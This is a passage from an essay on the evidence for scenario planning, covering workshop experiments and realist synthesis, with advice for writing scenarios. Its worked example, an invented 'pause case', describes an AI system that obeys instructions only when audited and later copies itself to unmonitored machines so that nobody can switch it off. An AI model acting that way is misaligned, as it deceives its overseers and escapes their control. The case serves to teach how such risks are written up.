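Other researchers have not consistently found that scenarios reduce confidence. In a 1996 experiment, Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology students forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that read none.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) tested experts on decisions that mattered to them. At three American transport agencies, transport executives, government planners and others considered investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. At two of the agencies, participants said before the workshop whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then spent the morning working on one scenario and the afternoon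 hearing how other groups had judged the same investments under different scenarios.

At one agency, a port, experts had changed about 69% of their 285 judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence had barely risen, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The changes depended on the scenario each expert had worked on. When a group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about it were more favourable than before, compared with 47% for all investments. Experts changed 37% of the judgements they had been certain of, compared with 71% of judgements in general.

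The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. The share of choices committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

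These workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. A day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical tests also treated the choices as independent, although the choices came from only 27 people who had spent the day talking to one another. The tests therefore make the shift look more certain than it is.

In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) count these workshops as a failure to replicate Schoemaker's result. However, Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in a recommendation, while Schoemaker measured the range around an estimate. A planner can become less sure how much freight a port will handle in 2040 but remain just as sure that the port needs a new railway line, because the line would be useful whether the volume is high or low. Derbyshire and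 colleagues also failed to find Schoemaker's proposed mechanism in their own experiment, which is better evidence against the mechanism than the workshops are. Multiple scenarios may still widen people's ranges, perhaps for some other reason.

### What changes people's thinking in a workshop

Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, asked how scenario workshops change people's thinking rather than whether they do. A realist synthesis reviews research to find the mechanisms behind an effect and the circumstances in which they operate. Frith and Tapinos give the example of security cameras in a car park, which may lead thieves to go elsewhere or remind drivers to lock their cars, but only if people notice them.

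They drew a list of six circumstances and ten mechanisms from four earlier works. They had eight circumstances and 15 mechanisms after searching more widely and reflecting on three workshops in the English health service. The circumstances included uncertainty about the future, enough time, support from leaders, a varied group and a setting in which people could safely disagree. In one earlier case they cite, the exercise failed because of how a chief executive behaved towards her senior managers.

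The mechanisms included having to state one's assumptions, hearing how others understood the problem, and meeting outsiders with unusual knowledge. Frith and Tapinos thought that perhaps only four were specific to scenarios: memorable stories, contrasting futures, working through the consequences of a decision, and the error of judging events more likely when they are described in more detail. Other kinds of strategic planning could supply most of the rest. Their case for including the error relies heavily on Schoemaker, and later failures to find the error weaken that case.

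The evidence from the health service is limited because Frith led the workshops himself, used the initial list to design them, and had no comparison group that worked without scenarios. Participants in one workshop used ready-made scenarios and did not think writing their own would have been more valuable, but they had not tried it. Participants in another said unprompted that they would rather have worked forward from the present than backward from a grid of imagined futures. Their preference is a reason to consider writing a pathway in chronological order, at least for people who are not used to long-term planning.

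Frith and Tapinos deliberately left out managers who only read reports of scenarios. Many of the mechanisms they list would not work for such readers, because they have no colleague to challenge their assumptions and no outsider to question. The scenario's writer has to put those challenges into the text.

### Can experiments test a method for open systems?

Some researchers doubt that experiments can reveal much about scenario planning. An experiment excludes other causes, but this isn't possible in a company, where a workshop's outcome depends on the group, the leader and the problem as well as on the scenarios. In their view, a result from students in a laboratory may not apply to managers in a company.

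Derbyshire and colleagues agree that social systems are open, but they do not think this makes experiments useless. They give the example of an illness with both social and biological causes. Doctors can test a drug and social support separately, then together, to see whether the combination does more than either alone. Testing the drug separately does not imply that it is the whole treatment.

They also recommend combining experiments with case studies. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) used company records to study why successful firms kept their old strategies after conditions changed. They then randomly assigned people to run an imaginary company whose past results were either good or bad, and kept everything else the same. The records showed how the problem developed in real firms, and the experiment showed that past success could cause it.

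Derbyshire and colleagues do not expect an exact repetition of an experiment to give the same result every time, because no two workshops are alike. They prefer to test the same idea with different methods and groups, and they expect a real effect to appear more often than not. This is reasonable, but it makes it easy to dismiss an experiment that finds nothing by saying that the group or the problem was unsuitable. Researchers can reduce this danger by saying in advance where the effect should appear and how many failures would make them give up the idea.

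Random assignment is also difficult in practice, because a company cannot easily put half its senior managers through a scenario exercise and keep the other half from hearing about it. Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned management students to a full scenario process, part of one or none. Using scenarios made the students less susceptible to how a choice was worded, and they rated their own decisions as better. But students working on an exercise may behave differently from managers with their own money and careers at stake.

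These obstacles matter less for written scenarios. People usually read alone, so researchers can randomly assign readers different versions of a text without disrupting a group. Derbyshire and colleagues note that online platforms make such experiments easy to run, although their volunteers may not resemble the officials and managers an author most wants to reach.

### Writing against specific errors

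An author can respond to each of these errors, but the evidence for the remedies is thinner than the evidence for the errors:

| What readers tend to do | What the author can do | Support for the remedy in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a plausible cause as a reason to think the outcome likely | Say why this outcome occurs and not its nearest rival | None |
| Judge a plan by the one scenario they know | Mark the conditions that the outcome depends on | None |
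| Raise their estimate as the story gains detail | Separate those conditions from details that only illustrate | None |
| Favour the branch that has a story | Give rival branches comparable detail | Some: experts who saw several scenarios chose more flexible plans, but there was no control group |
| Forget routes that the author left out | Name the omitted routes | Good: people gave the three branches far more weight when they could see them |
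| Give probabilities that cannot all be true | State how confident the author is, in figures that add up, and what would change them | Some, for the form of the figures; none for saying what would change them |

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests supports the last remedy. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, 25% made this mistake. Counting cases seems to help people see that one group contains the other, so "7 futures in 100" may prevent this mistake better than "a 7% chance".

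The remedies can interfere with one another. Two branches of equal length may seem equally likely, and detail may make both seem likelier than they are, so the author should state each branch's probability next to it. Naming omitted routes corrects one error, but splitting them into many small items can cause another, since readers may give each item extra weight. It is safer to divide all the routes to about the same level of detail.

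Even without experimental support, it is important to explain why a scenario's outcome is more likely than the closest alternative, because a list of alternatives does not show what would make one happen rather than another.

### The pause case written twice

Here is a short, invented account of the pause case that follows a single path:

> On a wet Thursday in March, Ruth Tanner noticed that the new system followed every instruction when an audit was due but ignored some at other times. Her manager softened her report before it reached the board. The directors argued until midnight. Their rival was three weeks behind, and an investor kept ringing the chairman. The directors voted five to two to carry on. By June the system was running the computers of two hundred companies. One night in August it copied itself to machines nobody was watching, and by the time the directors met again, nobody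 could switch it off.

Each event leads naturally to the next, so the ending seems hard to avoid. Nothing indicates whether the vote was close to going the other way, whether the investor affected it, or how often such a release would end in disaster. Rewritten by the practices in the table, the account might read:

> An AI developer's tests suggest that its new system ignores some instructions when no audit is due, and the board has to decide whether to pause. In 70 futures out of 100, the board carries on. The directors believe their rival is three weeks behind, and because a manager has softened the report, they think a flaw in one test could explain the results. They release the system in June, though the month is only an illustration. If the system really is misaligned, and customers let it run computers that nobody monitors, it could copy itself to other machines and become impossible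 to switch off. This happens in 7 of the 70 futures. In the other 30, the board pauses. An engineer takes her results straight to the directors, a different test shows the same pattern, and the directors decide that a public failure would do them more harm than losing their lead. Customers keep using the older system while the staff look for the fault. If the staff wrongly believe they have fixed it, they could still lose control after a later release. This happens in 1 of the 30 futures. The board is more likely to carry on because the directors believe their rival is close and they haven't seen the full results. With a six-month lead and the full results, they would probably pause. Altogether, the developer loses control of the system in about 8 futures in 100, not counting theft of the system, a similar fault in the rival's system, or slow dependence on systems that pass every test. All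 the numbers are rough judgements. If a different kind of test found nothing wrong, the 7 would fall to about 2, and if the system had already copied itself during a trial, the 7 would rise to about 20.

The rewrite omits the weather, the late meeting and the engineer's name because they don't affect the outcome. It keeps the softened report, which the vote depends on. The investor's calls were harder to classify. The rewrite leaves them out on the assumption that the directors would have voted the same way without them. If that is wrong, the calls belong among the conditions, and readers who know the company can point out the mistake.

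The new version also gives critics specific numbers to dispute. Someone who thinks boards nearly always carry on can raise the 70 to 95. If the chance of losing control within each branch stays the same, the total rises only from about 8 futures in 100 to between 9 and 10. Someone who thinks the danger after release is three times as high gets a total of about 22. In this account, disagreement about the system therefore affects the total more than disagreement about the vote.

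### The cost in length and vividness

The rewritten account is about three times as long as the original and much duller. Few people would repeat it to a friend, and Frith and Tapinos thought memorable stories were among the mechanisms specific to scenarios. "Scenario Scrutiny" already acknowledges that scenarios are slow to read and that probabilities fit awkwardly into a story. Marking conditions and adding a rival branch make both problems worse.

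If an author puts the vivid version of a scenario before the careful one, people who stop early will read only the version likely to mislead them about probabilities. That may be an acceptable risk in a newspaper article meant to show that a danger exists. In a briefing on how much to spend on reducing the danger, the careful version should come first, and the vivid one may be unnecessary.

An experiment could show whether the extra length is worth it. Researchers might randomly assign 900 people to read the original story, the rewrite, or a single sentence saying that a developer may lose control of a new system. They would have to remove the probabilities from the rewrite so that readers couldn't just copy them. Everyone would estimate the chance of losing control, name any change that could have prevented it, and answer the same questions a month later. The practices would have failed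 if readers of the rewrite named no more of the conditions than readers of the story and gave probabilities for pausing and carrying on that were no more consistent.
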